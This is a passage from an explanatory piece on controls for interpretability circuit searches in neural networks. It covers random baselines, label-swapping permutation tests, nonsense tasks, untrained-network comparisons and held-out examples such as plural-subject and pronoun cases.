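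The totals probably overstate the disagreement, since they can include circuits that aren't minimal, and some may differ only in parts that do nothing. The researchers acknowledge that tiny networks may not be representative of language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. They also consider a looser standard, which accepts several explanations if each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. That would be enough for someone who wants to edit a model. A claim that particular neurons carry the plural has to meet a stricter standard, because another group of neurons might support a different claim equally well.

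### Comparing the search with itself

The simplest control compares the core group with random groups of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones, and every circuit outperforms all 100. Zhang's circuits agreed with the model on about 90% of images, while random circuits of equal size agreed on at most 68%.

Beating random groups is a weak test for a group found by search. The nonsense circuit would almost certainly beat random groups of 30 nodes too. A fairer comparison runs the same search on a problem where there is nothing to find.

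*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers (2026)* controls for this by randomly swapping the labels within matched pairs and repeating the whole selection procedure. To test a group of neurons for the plural, a researcher would flip a coin for each pair, such as "The parents near the car" and "The parent near the car", to decide whether to swap its labels, then run the full search again. If there were no real connection to the labels, the original group would have a 1% chance of scoring better than the groups from all 99 such searches. The paper warns that passing this control doesn't show that the group is minimal, unique or correctly named.

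Random labels are hard to fit because they follow no rule. The nonsense task is a stricter control, since its answers depend on the same information as the real task and only the words differ. Both controls are useful, and for each the researcher should report the size of the group as well as its score, because the difference between 10 and 30 nodes is more informative than the fact that both searches succeeded.

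Another control is to run the search on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced all the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In many settings, features from these random models were about as easy to describe as those from trained models, particularly in the larger models. But in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly still responded to one or a few.

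For narrowing, the test has to measure success on the task, because an untrained model has no useful behaviour to preserve. Earlier studies of image models found that masks can make a random network perform well. If the search finds a group in a random network that is as small and accurate as the one in the trained model, the search may have created the ability. One commenter on the replication objected that finding something useful among random parts isn't evidence about what the parts of a trained network are for. That is a fair reason not to dismiss a group outright, but showing that the model uses the group would still require other evidence.

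The last control is to test the group on new examples, which help most when rival explanations predict different answers. A few sentences with two female names would have exposed the faulty pronoun circuits, which no number of new sentences with two names of different genders would have done. The test should compare the group's answers with the intact model's, so if the model outputs "is" after a difficult plural subject, a faithful group should make the same mistake.
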